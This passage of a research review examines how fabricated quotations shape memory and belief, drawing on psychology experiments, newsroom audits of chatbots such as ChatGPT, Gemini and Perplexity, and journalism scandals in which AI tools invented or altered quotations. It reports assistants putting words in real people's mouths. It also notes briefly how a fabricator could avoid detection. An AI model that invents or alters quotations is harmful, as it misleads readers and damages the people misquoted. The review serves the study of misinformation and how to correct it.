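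If Asch was right, a false attribution can change what a quotation means without changing its words. The Supreme Court's test for altered quotations does not cover such a case, because it compares the printed words with the speaker's actual words. Some weeks after reading the line under Lenin's name, a student would probably remember only the gist, that Lenin had called for revolution, which is further from Jefferson's letter than anything on the page.

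Asch's explanation works better for opinions, which leave room for interpretation, than for plain facts. In the advertising experiment, students found believable claims more credible under the testing foundation's label, although the claims meant the same thing under either label. Similarly, in one of the experiments that used stories with false facts, 52 students read a story whose narrator, Wanda, was either a thoughtful woman with an excellent memory or an absent-minded one who tended to invent details. Students who had read a false fact gave it as their answer 53% of the time if Wanda was reliable and 39% if she wasn't. No interpretation of "the largest ocean" makes the Atlantic the right answer, so the narrator's reputation must have raised belief directly. Students accepted correct facts equally from either Wanda.

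Students gave the false answer 39% of the time when the narrator was unreliable, compared with 2% when they had read the correct version of the fact. So discrediting the speaker throughout the story removed only about a quarter of the effect.

These experiments all measured whether people agreed with a statement or believed it, not whether they thought the named person had really said it. A respected name could raise agreement without making the attribution more believable, and might even make it less believable if the words seemed unworthy of the speaker. When Herbold and colleagues put real answers under other panellists' names, people found them much less authentic, so a name doesn't make just any words credible. A fabricated quotation probably gains the most credibility when the speaker is respected and the words suit them, because the reader then accepts both the attribution and the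 claim.

### Plausible and implausible changes

In *Pilgrims sailing the Titanic*, Hinze, Slaten and colleagues (2014) varied how plausible a false fact was. Participants read stories in which the Pilgrims sailed to America on the Mayflower (correct), the Godspeed (wrong but plausible) or the Titanic (implausible). On a later general knowledge test, people repeated the plausible errors significantly more often than the implausible ones. In a second experiment, participants said what they were thinking as they read. They expressed more scepticism about the implausible errors, and often failed to notice the plausible ones or accepted them outright.

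Marsh and Yang (2017) explain such lapses with a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. According to partial match theory, people check what they hear against memory only roughly, and accept it if it is close enough. This habit is sensible because ordinary speech is full of slips, but it also makes people more likely to accept altered quotations than wholly invented ones. "Stupid trade war" is close to what Trudeau said, and a reader who had watched him say it could easily miss the difference.

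Plausibility also affects memories of people's own lives. *Planting False Childhood Memories* reports an experiment in which 51 high school students heard descriptions of events that had supposedly happened to them at the age of eight. Three were true and two were false, one describing a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish ritual. Seven of the 29 Catholic students, and none of the 22 Jewish students, remembered only the Catholic event. Three Jewish students and one Catholic student remembered only the Jewish event, and two students remembered both. The numbers are small, but they run in the expected direction and suggest that a false memory needs related knowledge or experience to build on. In a related experiment, information that made a childhood medical procedure seem plausible increased people's confidence that they had undergone it, apparently without leading more of them to remember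 it. So plausibility may increase false belief more than false memory.

A plausible falsehood may also be harder to correct. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025) starts from an experiment by Vorms and colleagues in which participants learned whether each of a series of statements was true. When the statements were plausible, participants were later better at identifying the true ones as true than the false ones as false, as would be expected if they were guessing from plausibility.

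Applying this to quotations takes some care. A story about the Pilgrims contradicts a specific fact that most American students have learned, but most readers can judge an invented quotation only by what they know of a politician's views, as viewers of the out-of-character Pelosi videos did. A quotation that reverses the politician's position can therefore seem plausible to readers who don't know that position.

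### When true material gives the fake away

The material around a fabricated quotation can also make it less credible. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 Polish students one of three dialogues each, in which an AI assistant recommended exercise for mental health. One was accurate, another included unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third relied on pure inventions, such as electromagnetic fields from the muscles. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.30, the moderately false one at 3.73 and the wildly false one at 3.36. The last two scores were not reliably different, although with 33 students in each group a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

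Here the false claims lowered trust in the whole conversation, rather than gaining credibility from the true ones as people fear. This effect seems to depend on readers noticing that something is wrong. Once they did, further false claims reduced trust only slightly more. On this evidence, a fabricator does best by making sure that no line arouses readers' suspicion.

Readers notice more errors when they have a reason to check. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, used a 19-page story about a kidnapping whose characters discussed 16 general claims, half in a true form and half in a false one, such as that seat belts do not save lives. Other students, asked beforehand to choose between the two forms, picked the true one about 92% of the time. Even so, readers of the story made twice as many mistakes about a claim after reading its false form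 as after reading its true form. Mistakes fell substantially when Rapp and colleagues asked readers to correct errors as they read, which makes readers recall the right answer.

Accurate information helps protect people against errors if it is fresh. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, participants who had studied the correct answers a few minutes before the stories were better protected than those who had studied them a week before. Expertise also helps. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested graduate students in biology and history with questions that contained errors. The students caught more errors in their own subject, but still missed some. By the same reasoning, a genuine quotation that clearly states a politician's position could protect readers against an invented one that contradicts it a few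 lines later.

Checking genuine quotations can lead a reader to the false one, but it can also reassure them. Suppose an article contains ten quotations, one of them invented, and a careful reader looks up three at random. The chance of hitting the invented one is 3 in 10. The other seven times in ten, the reader finds three genuine quotations and reasonably trusts the rest more. If the reader began with no idea what share of the quotations were genuine, the probability that the next one is genuine, after k successful checks, is

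(k + 1)/(k + 2),

a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. With no checks it gives 50%, and after three it gives 80%. This is no mistake on the reader's part, since six of the remaining seven quotations are genuine. Accurate surroundings make the invented line more credible here because they are good evidence about the article, and the line benefits from evidence that happens not to apply to it.

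Readers are more likely to catch the invented quotation if all ten are attributed to the same source, such as a speech, because anyone who opens the transcript to check one can quickly search for the others and find that the invented line is missing. A fabricator would do better to attribute them to different interviews that are hard to find. A chatbot can have the same effect, without any such strategy, by giving vague sources or none.

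### Varying the share of genuine quotations

None of these experiments varied how many genuine quotations surrounded an invented one. The story and chatbot experiments used fixed proportions of true and false material, and the health dialogue experiments varied how false the claims were but did not count them. The claim that genuine quotations make a fake one more believable is therefore an inference from experiments on other questions.

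A direct test would not be difficult. Participants would read a short profile of a politician they know of, containing eight quotations. One of these, the critical line, would be invented, and everyone would see it in the same place. Some participants would see seven genuine quotations among the rest, some would see four, and others only one. To measure guessing, another group would read the profile without the critical line. A month later, everyone would take the same kind of memory test suggested for the *Question Time* answers.

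If a higher share of genuine quotations raised false attributions from 30% to 40%, the experimenters would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more to allow for dropouts during the month. They could test the other two claims on the same participants. Half would read about a politician they respect and half about one they don't, and within each half, some would see an invented quotation that was in character and the rest one that was out of character. The share of genuine quotations could affect readers only if they could tell that some were genuine. Groh and colleagues' participants could barely do this from transcripts, even when they were looking for fakes. Some readers should therefore get links to recordings of the genuine quotations, and the experimenters should track who opens them, because those readers are most likely to notice which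 quotation has no recording.

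## How long false attributions last and whether warnings remove them

Most of the experimenters described so far tested people within minutes, which is too soon to show how long a false attribution lasts. A few psychologists have waited between a week and six months. They used invented articles and news stories, not short quotations, but their results suggest that people can keep believing an uncorrected falsehood for at least five weeks. Corrections seem to reduce people's belief in a falsehood more than their memory of it.

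### Five weeks and six months later

In *Making up History*, Polage (2012) gave 44 psychology students ten short news stories each, five true and five false, and presented them all as real. According to one false story, California was about to limit the number of credit cards that people deep in debt could obtain. The students guessed what kind of publication each story came from, estimated its date and wrote a headline for it. Half read the five false stories that Polage planned to test, and the others read different false stories. Five weeks later, 38 students returned, and both groups rated the five test stories on scales from 1 to 8.

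| Rating after five weeks | Had read the stories | Had not read them |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible the story was | 5.43 | 4.13 |
| How true it was | 5.15 | 3.93 |
| How much they knew about it | 2.03 | 1.08 |
| How sure they were of having heard it outside the experiment | 6.16 | 2.05 |

The last row shows by far the largest difference. Students who had come across the stories only in Polage's experiment were fairly sure they had heard them elsewhere, such as on the news or from other people. Oddly, they also claimed to know almost nothing about the stories. Perhaps the stories only felt familiar, and the students assumed they had heard them on the news. Some may also have misread the question. The averages are a better guide than the significance tests, because Polage prints the same test result for two different ratings.

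Nobody had told these students that the stories were false, so they had no warning to forget. Polage also tested them only once, so it is unclear whether their belief had grown or shrunk since the first session. Still, the mistake about outside sources would matter for a quotation, because a reader who thinks a line was "in the news" has more reason to believe a politician said it than one who remembers a single website. Polage cites experiments by Fragale and Heath in which people believed repeated statements more and tended to attribute believable ones to the magazine *Consumer Reports* rather than a tabloid.

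A single reading can affect memory for much longer than five weeks. In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) followed up with 630 people six months after they took part in the Irish referendum survey. Some were shown a true story from the first survey again, about athletes or actors who had backed one side, and 70% of them said they remembered the event. Others were shown whichever of the two stories they had not seen before, and 44% of them said they remembered it. The 26-point difference presumably comes from having read a few lines in the first survey, although these events were real and the reading may have strengthened memories that people already had.

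### How a distrusted message gains ground

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, used something closer to a fabricated quotation. They wrote articles on four topical questions, put other sources' names at the end, and told Yale students that the articles were excerpts from recent newspapers and magazines. Some students read an article about atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Before the experiment, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1% for Pravda.

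The main results come from 61 students who answered questions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss counted how many opinions had moved towards an article's position and subtracted those that had moved away. Immediately after reading, the net shift was 23% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Over the next four weeks, the shift for trusted sources fell 10.7 points to about 12%, while the shift for distrusted sources rose 7.4 points to about 14%, a gain known as the sleeper effect.

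Hovland and Weiss also asked who had written each article. Across all groups, students named the supposed author correctly in 91% of cases straight after reading and 63% four weeks later. This is probably the best available estimate of how long people remember an uncorrected false attribution, though a rough one. The articles were longer than quotations, and answering the question the first time may have helped students remember the name. Some students who wrote "Oppenheimer" may also have meant only that his name was in the booklet.

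Students who disagreed with an article from a distrusted source forgot the source most often. Their recall of its name fell from 93% to 55%, compared with a fall from 93% to 77% among students who agreed with such an article. If the same is true of disreputable websites, readers who at first reject an invented quotation will often be the ones who forget where it came from.

Readers who forget the named speaker of a quotation may still find the idea persuasive, but they no longer attribute it to anyone. The sleeper effect can therefore add to false attributions only if readers remember the speaker but forget where they read the quotation or that they were warned about it.

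Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports to see when the sleeper effect appears. They looked at messages that came with a reason for distrust (a "discounting cue"), such as an unreliable author or a note saying that the message was false. On average, agreement with these messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and the later one. Agreement rose by the same amount among people who had read no message, so there was no general sleeper effect. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

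The effect did appear, at about 0.25, when the cue came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they read. The timing matters because readers first need to find the message convincing. A cue at the end cancels the message's influence for a while, but people forget the cue sooner than the arguments. When the cue comes first, they may never take the arguments seriously. In keeping with this account, the effect was larger in experiments where fewer people remembered the cue. In one set of experiments, between 0.5% and 6% of participants still recalled the note discrediting the message at the later test.

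Notes saying that a message was false produced a sleeper effect of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for messages from distrusted authors. But the notes always came after the message, which probably explains part of the difference. Kumkale and Albarracín found that the length of the delay made no clear difference.

A newspaper correction meets these conditions rather well. It arrives after people have read a striking quotation, and those who cared about the subject will have thought about what they read. But the experiments measured participants' opinions on questions such as the four-day working week, not their memory of who had made a remark.

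### Warnings shown before a false confession

If people forget warnings that come afterwards, warning them first might work better. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local government official, admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake".

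Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, or whether someone had seen Palmer eating a burger, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake confession. In the control version of the Carter video, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
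|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |
| Deepfake with specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Real video, no warning | – | 2.18 | 2.00 |

In the second experiment, participants who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. The fake confession raised ratings by about 2.4 points compared with the control group, and the warning removed about 1.5 of those points, a little under two-thirds.

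Some people doubted the warning, but that doesn't explain the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake said they thought it was fake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 54% of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. They accepted that Carter never said the words, so they had made no false attribution, but the words still affected their judgement of him. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

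Clark and Lewandowsky have some doubt about this result because participants had to judge a fictional man by a fake video inside an invented story, and some may have lost track of what was supposed to be real. The researchers found no sign of such confusion in the participants' written explanations, but they could not rule it out. The doubt seems reasonable, because participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, and someone who reads a story about a bribe may assume that there was a bribe. Voters know much more about a real politician, which could make a warning work better or, if they already dislike the politician, worse.

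Warnings also affected how people judged real videos. In the second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the fake confession from 2.14 to 0.73 and for the real one from 2.18 to 1.49. The reminder did not make participants noticeably more likely to call either video fake. When the researchers falsely flagged the real video as a deepfake, its rating fell to 1.29. A politician who did say something embarrassing could benefit from the same doubt. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

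### Discrediting the speaker as well

Clark and Lewandowsky then worked with another team to test whether a warning works better when the speaker also seems unreliable (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*). They ran two experiments in Britain with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named the driver as Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician. Some saw a warning first.

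In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the version with the Indian accent more reliable and thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to weaken the accusation, because earlier research had found that people trust foreign accents less. They suspect that British listeners more easily noticed something artificial about a voice with a familiar accent.

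In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the unfavorable introduction each lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt. Together they only halved the deepfake's effect, compared with a respected witness and no warning. The warning made less difference when the introduction was unfavorable, perhaps because viewers were already less convinced.

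Discrediting the supposed speaker would be a poor remedy for a fabricated quotation even if it worked, because that person is its victim. Spearing and colleagues make a similar point about deepfakes of public figures and suggest testing whether it helps to discredit the maker of the fake instead.

Neither team tested participants again later, so the results show how much influence remains right after people read a warning. In the advertising experiment, students forgot most of the labels within ten minutes, which suggests that a warning will have less effect after a month.

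### Remembering without believing

Researchers who run false-memory experiments must correct the falsehoods afterwards, and some have checked whether the corrections last. Before the referendum, Murphy showed participants their invented stories again, each preceded by the word "FALSE". Six months later, 14% of those who returned reported remembering the poster story, down from 24% in the first survey. The rate was 21% among 474 new recruits, who had never seen the correction.

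Part of that difference may be general wariness. The returning participants were also less likely than the new recruits to remember a new invented story, about Facebook apologising for foreign interference (9% against 16%). The gap was seven points for both stories, so the earlier correction may have taught people to distrust these researchers' surveys as much as it taught them the truth about the posters. However, the correction did not make the false story more memorable. People who saw the same version of the poster story twice were no more likely to remember it than people who saw the version about the other side.

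Only 5% of the returning participants who explained how they had spotted the fakes mentioned the earlier survey. One wrote, "I remember hearing about this fake news story doing the rounds". That person remembered the correction but misremembered its source, which did no harm.

In *Debriefing works*, 1,547 people answered questions a week after reading invented stories about COVID-19 and learning that they were false. At the end of this session, after another correction, the researchers asked about memory and belief separately. Depending on the story, 18% to 25% chose "I have a memory of this, BUT I don't believe it happened". For three of the stories, 2% to 3% still both remembered and believed the event. For the fourth, about a contact-tracing app, 12% did, and another 10% believed it without remembering it.

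Some of these memories were probably of the first session. But other experimenters have found the same pattern with richer false memories. Murphy and colleagues describe an experiment by Otgaar and others, who planted a false childhood memory and then told participants that the event had never happened. Of those who had described the memory, 40% still had it but no longer believed it. In another experiment, by a different Clark and colleagues, participants watched a video doctored to show them doing things they had not done. When they learned of the deception, their belief weakened, but the false memories were not eliminated.

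A correction can raise d in the formula (1 − d) × g, because a reader who still remembers the line may remember either the unreliable page or the correction, though both memories can fade.

### The missing test and the nearest substitutes

None of the experimenters described so far showed people a quotation that a chatbot had invented for a real person and asked them, days or weeks later, whether that person had said it. We have to infer how long such false attributions last from experiments that each lack part of this design.

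The best substitute is Hovland and Weiss's experiment, because it combined invented text, real names, a four-week delay and a question about who the author was. It is old and small, and it had no control group that hadn't read the articles, so we can't tell how many students would have picked Oppenheimer by guessing. Polage's experiment is next best, with such a control group and a slightly longer delay, but its stories had no speaker to remember.

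The Irish follow-up had the longest delay and concerned a real campaign, but everyone in it who had seen the invented stories had also seen the correction. The researchers also did not ask again about the campaigner's remark, the only story that contained invented speech. The experiment in which a chatbot added false details to people's memories of a robbery film is less relevant. It tested people after a week, but on what they had seen, not on what someone had said. The deepfake experiments are the least relevant because they had no delay and did not test whether people remembered the speaker.

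The poster on invented statements from the 2016 presidential debate would rank near the top if its abstract gave the delay.

### What a correction has to supply

Telling people to be careful seems to have little effect. In *Debriefing works*, some participants saw a poster urging them to think before sharing news, then read the COVID-19 stories. The poster made no consistent difference to how well they told true stories from false ones, either then or a week later. The corrections that did reduce belief identified the particular story as one the researchers had made up and included a relevant fact, such as that an app had no known connection to the company in the story.

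That added fact may matter a great deal because, on one account of the continued influence effect, people build a mental model of an event, and a bare retraction leaves a hole in it. Spearing and colleagues suggest this may be why their warnings fell short. Participants had no suspect for the accident other than Whittaker, so they may have kept using the accusation against him even after they were supposed to discard it.

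A correction can replace a false quotation with different kinds of information, depending on how the quotation went wrong. A correction to ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" can supply Trudeau's actual words, and a correction to "balanced and fair" can name Svyrydenko as the speaker. Nobody said the passage attributed to Kara Swisher, so a correction can only explain that it arose because an author used chatbots in writing his book. Nobody has tested whether such corrections work better than a plain "she never said this", so their advantage is inferred from research on accidents and crimes.

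The formula also suggests that a correction should work better if it gives the person's real view. Readers who forget a plain denial go back to guessing from plausibility, whereas learning the real view makes the false line less plausible. Lisa Feldman Barrett's reply, for example, said that emotions are not reactions at all. A reader who remembers only that will find it hard to believe she said the invented line about "reactions to truth". This doesn't help when the invented quotation matches the speaker's real opinions, as the one attributed to Lee McIntyre did, but the false attribution also does less harm then.

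Where readers see the correction probably matters too. Hovland and Weiss thought the sleeper effect might disappear if people were reminded of the distrusted source when they gave their opinion, and were testing this. By the same reasoning, a correction should appear next to the quotation wherever people are likely to see it again. A notice on the original page doesn't help a reader who finds the quotation in someone else's article six months later.

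## Invented quotations in chatbot answers and in published work

Newsroom checks of chatbots give the best estimate of how often people come across fabricated quotations outside memory experiments. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters examined how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

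### How journalists judged the quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an audit organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Broadcasters from 18 countries, most of them working in their own language, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and did not try to trip the assistants up. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

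The reviewers compared every quotation, whole or partial, with the source the assistant cited, and checked whether the answer named the right speaker. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and recorded lesser problems separately. This threshold is close to the Supreme Court's test for altered quotations. Each broadcaster's team then rechecked every significant rating.

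| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant problem | Lesser problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

The journalists could not judge the remaining answers. Counting both kinds of problem, 40% of the answers with quotations did not meet the usual newsroom standard of exact words attributed to the right speaker. Quotations appeared in 39% of all answers, so about one answer in 21 contained a seriously faulty quotation.

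The 12% is a share of answers, not quotations, and it includes altered and misattributed quotations as well as invented ones. Because the journalists checked against the cited source, an assistant could fail by linking a genuine quotation to the wrong article, or pass by accurately copying a false one from a website. Some failures could not have caused a false attribution. For example, Gemini wrote that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, with the last words in quotation marks. The phrase was not in the source it cited, but the answer named no speaker to whom readers could attribute it.

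Most of the errors don't seem to come from a lack of access to the correct wording. Of the 128 answers with a significant problem, 87 cited the broadcaster that was checking them as the source of a faulty quotation.

These figures leave out the extra questions that some broadcasters asked. In answering one of the BBC's, about the strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered another. It quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. In the BBC article, she called them "savage pay cuts" and said that members couldn't afford them "with no mitigation". The meaning is much the same, and a court applying Kennedy's test would probably accept the change. But without "savage", the new wording is blander. Keenan and colleagues found that people remember insults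 and colourful phrases best, so readers would probably forget this version sooner than the real one.

Perplexity made a smaller but more damaging change when it quoted the European Parliament, without naming it, on Türkiye's bid to join the EU. The Parliament said that the criteria for membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet".

### Earlier and later audits

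The BBC had run a smaller test of the same assistants in December 2024. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that 62 answers quoted BBC articles, and that the BBC found eight quotations that an assistant had altered or that did not appear in the article, a rate of 13%. None of the eight came from ChatGPT. With so few answers, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 23%, and the BBC had used mostly paid versions in this test, so the two tests can't show whether the assistants' quotations got better or worse in the six months between them.

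Companies have since replaced the models in both tests. In the 2025 audit, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the broadcasters don't seem to have published a newer count of faulty quotations.

Other organisations audited chatbots in 2026, but their results don't show how often chatbots invent quotations. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that put 2,100 questions about the day's news to each of six chatbots in February. Many got more than 90% right, but the questions were multiple choice, so a chatbot could pick the right option and still invent a quotation while explaining it. The audit's paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), also found no reliable link between how often a chatbot cited sources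 and how often it was right. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, none of them specific to quotations. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, but that figure covers errors of every kind.

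A small test from special education comes closer. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models drafted education plans for pupils from transcripts of interviews with their parents. Each plan had to quote the parent's concerns, and a program checked whether each quotation appeared exactly in the transcript. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick passed about 95% of the time, but GPT-5.4 passed 47% and Gemini 3 Flash 41%. When the program ignored punctuation, the last two both passed 59% of the time.

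There were only ten interviews, and the instructions didn't require exact wording, so a model that tidied a sentence did not violate them. But a reporter who asks a chatbot what somebody said about a subject gives an equally loose instruction, and may then put the answer in quotation marks. At least two of the published cases began roughly this way.

### From a summary to a quotation

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, became fellow for journalism and society at its publisher, Mediahuis, in October 2025. His work there included exploring how newsrooms could use AI responsibly. The following March, NRC reported that 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since his appointment contained fabricated quotations, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that there were dozens of these quotations,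 and that seven of the people quoted told NRC they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended him over the quotations.

*Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article by one of the people he misquoted, reprints his explanation that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He said he had put words into people's mouths that he should have presented as paraphrases. The CJR writer replied that there was nothing to paraphrase.

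The writer also spent some time checking whether they had ever said anything about "immersive knowledge", and concluded only that they had not said it "as far as I can tell". People who speak in public for a living can't remember everything they have said, so even the supposed speaker of a fabricated quotation may have to check.

Vandermeersch's tools included ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook", according to Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI*. The last is presumably NotebookLM, Google's program for working with a user's own documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a reporting task based on 300 documents about the legal and political disputes over TikTok. They found at least one hallucination in 40% of outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% of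 those from NotebookLM.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added unsupported descriptions of their sources, or presented an opinion as a general statement when the document had attributed it to somebody. Although the second error removes a speaker instead of adding one, it could easily lead to a fabricated quotation. A writer who works from such a summary can't see which claims were somebody's opinion, so when a claim seems to need a speaker, the writer or the next chatbot has to guess who it was.

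The New York Times made a similar mistake on 14 April 2026, when its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats". The article said the remark came from a speech in March, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times said in an editors' note that its reporter should have checked the tool's output.

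This is a paraphrase inside quotation marks, like the phrase that Rosenbaum attributed to Lee McIntyre, but it could do more harm. The line attributed to McIntyre was abstract and fitted his work, whereas "turncoats" is an insult that readers are likely to remember and that could make Poilievre sound harsher than he was. People who already disliked him would probably believe it most readily, judging by the evidence from Irish and American voters.

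### Quotations altered during editing

The New York Times found more than half a dozen faulty quotations in the parts of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* that it reviewed. Five months later, Rosenbaum put the total at 26, in a book with more than 400 citations. He had used AI tools to organise his research, summarise documents and refine his language, and he now thinks they rewrote at least some of the quotations later in the work, while he was using AI on the text.

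That would explain altered quotations better than invented ones. Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to both the wording and the ideas in the lines attributed to her, and she would have been less likely to object to the ideas if a tool had only polished her sentences. Some of the 26 may therefore have begun as summaries, as Vandermeersch's did.

An error introduced during editing is especially hard for a writer to catch, because the writer may remember copying the quotation correctly months earlier and not realize that it has since changed. Rosenbaum's editors and proofreaders made more than 4,000 tracked changes over the five rounds of editing, so one more would hardly have stood out.

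The Ars Technica case has the least public detail. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that Benj Edwards, who covered AI, lost his job over the invented quotations in the retracted article about an AI agent that had gone rogue.

Edwards, Rosenbaum and Vandermeersch all worked on AI and presumably knew that chatbots make things up, but this general knowledge did not protect them. General warnings about errors also failed to protect the students who read stories containing false facts. Writers may also lose track of which sentences came from a chatbot, as participants did after a week in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment.

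### Who noticed, and what they corrected

People outside the publications seem to have noticed most of these errors first. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, became suspicious of Vandermeersch's write-up of a CJR issue about the future of journalism. The write-up quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, and CJR says that none of them appeared in the issue. Vandermeersch attributed all eight quotations to a single publication, so anyone who opened it could check them together. Van den Bos then looked through the rest of the newsletter.

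A reader named Iris questioned the quotation in a Bluesky reply to the reporter the day after the Poilievre article appeared, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after her reply.

Rosenbaum's errors came to light when Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at the Times, emailed him to ask for a citation for a quotation attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Rosenbaum writes that by the end of that afternoon, Mullin was convinced he had found something bigger.

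The corrections took different forms:

- The Times replaced the Poilievre quotation with real lines from a speech he gave in April. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reprints at some length, explains how the error arose and says that Poilievre did not call the politicians turncoats in his speech.
- Rosenbaum has produced a new edition that quotes Kara Swisher correctly, and he checked the quotation with her by text message.
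- Ars Technica withdrew the whole article.
- The Irish Independent removed several of Vandermeersch's articles from its website, according to Briefly. Vandermeersch admitted to a second mistake, which was that he had not corrected the quotations himself at once and had left the job to NRC (Stephens (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*, reports this).

The Times's correction is the most useful to a reader, because it gives the speaker's actual words and explains the false line. But it reaches few of the people who need it. The note sits at the bottom of an article that no longer contains the quotation, so it mostly informs people who never saw the error. Those who read the article during its first 17 days have little reason to return to it, and the quotation remains on page A7 of the printed copies. Removing an article may help its past readers even less,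 unless a notice identifies the false lines. CJR reports that the Times also emailed its freelance contributors to remind them of its rules for submitted work.

### Where the quotations went next

News coverage of the error spread the passage attributed to Swisher well beyond Rosenbaum's book. The Times printed it in full, the Miami Herald reprinted the Times story, and FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) copied it from the Times. All three included Swisher's denial.

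Within days, the wording of the invented Swisher quotation had changed. In Rosenbaum's book, she describes a model as "ultimately empty behind the surface". *At the blacksmith's, an AI knife* (2026), in the English edition of the Catalan newspaper Ara, makes clear that Swisher never said this, but it quotes the phrase as "hollow beneath the surface, ultimately", presumably because somebody translated the passage into Catalan and then back into English.

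These copies probably do little harm. In the Irish follow-up study, repeating a false story with a correction did not make it more memorable. Some readers will still remember the mirror after forgetting the denial, and they may then credit Swisher with the idea. It will seem in character because she is a well-known critic of technology companies.

Copies of an invented quotation that don't mention the denial are more dangerous and much harder to trace. Someone who read "turncoats" in the printed newspaper and repeated it in a speech or column would have had no reason to doubt it, and might not have mentioned the Times. Searching for reports of the error finds only the copies that mention it. The invented quotations in Vandermeersch's work spread before anyone corrected them, reaching the Irish Independent's website as well as his newsletter.

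Chatbots can pick up false quotations from the press as well as supply them. That may be how ChatGPT got the "stupid trade war" quotation it attributed to Justin Trudeau. An assistant that searches the web could also repeat an invented quotation from a newspaper's site and link to the newspaper as its source. A journalist following the EBU's method would then rate the quotation as accurate because it matched the source.

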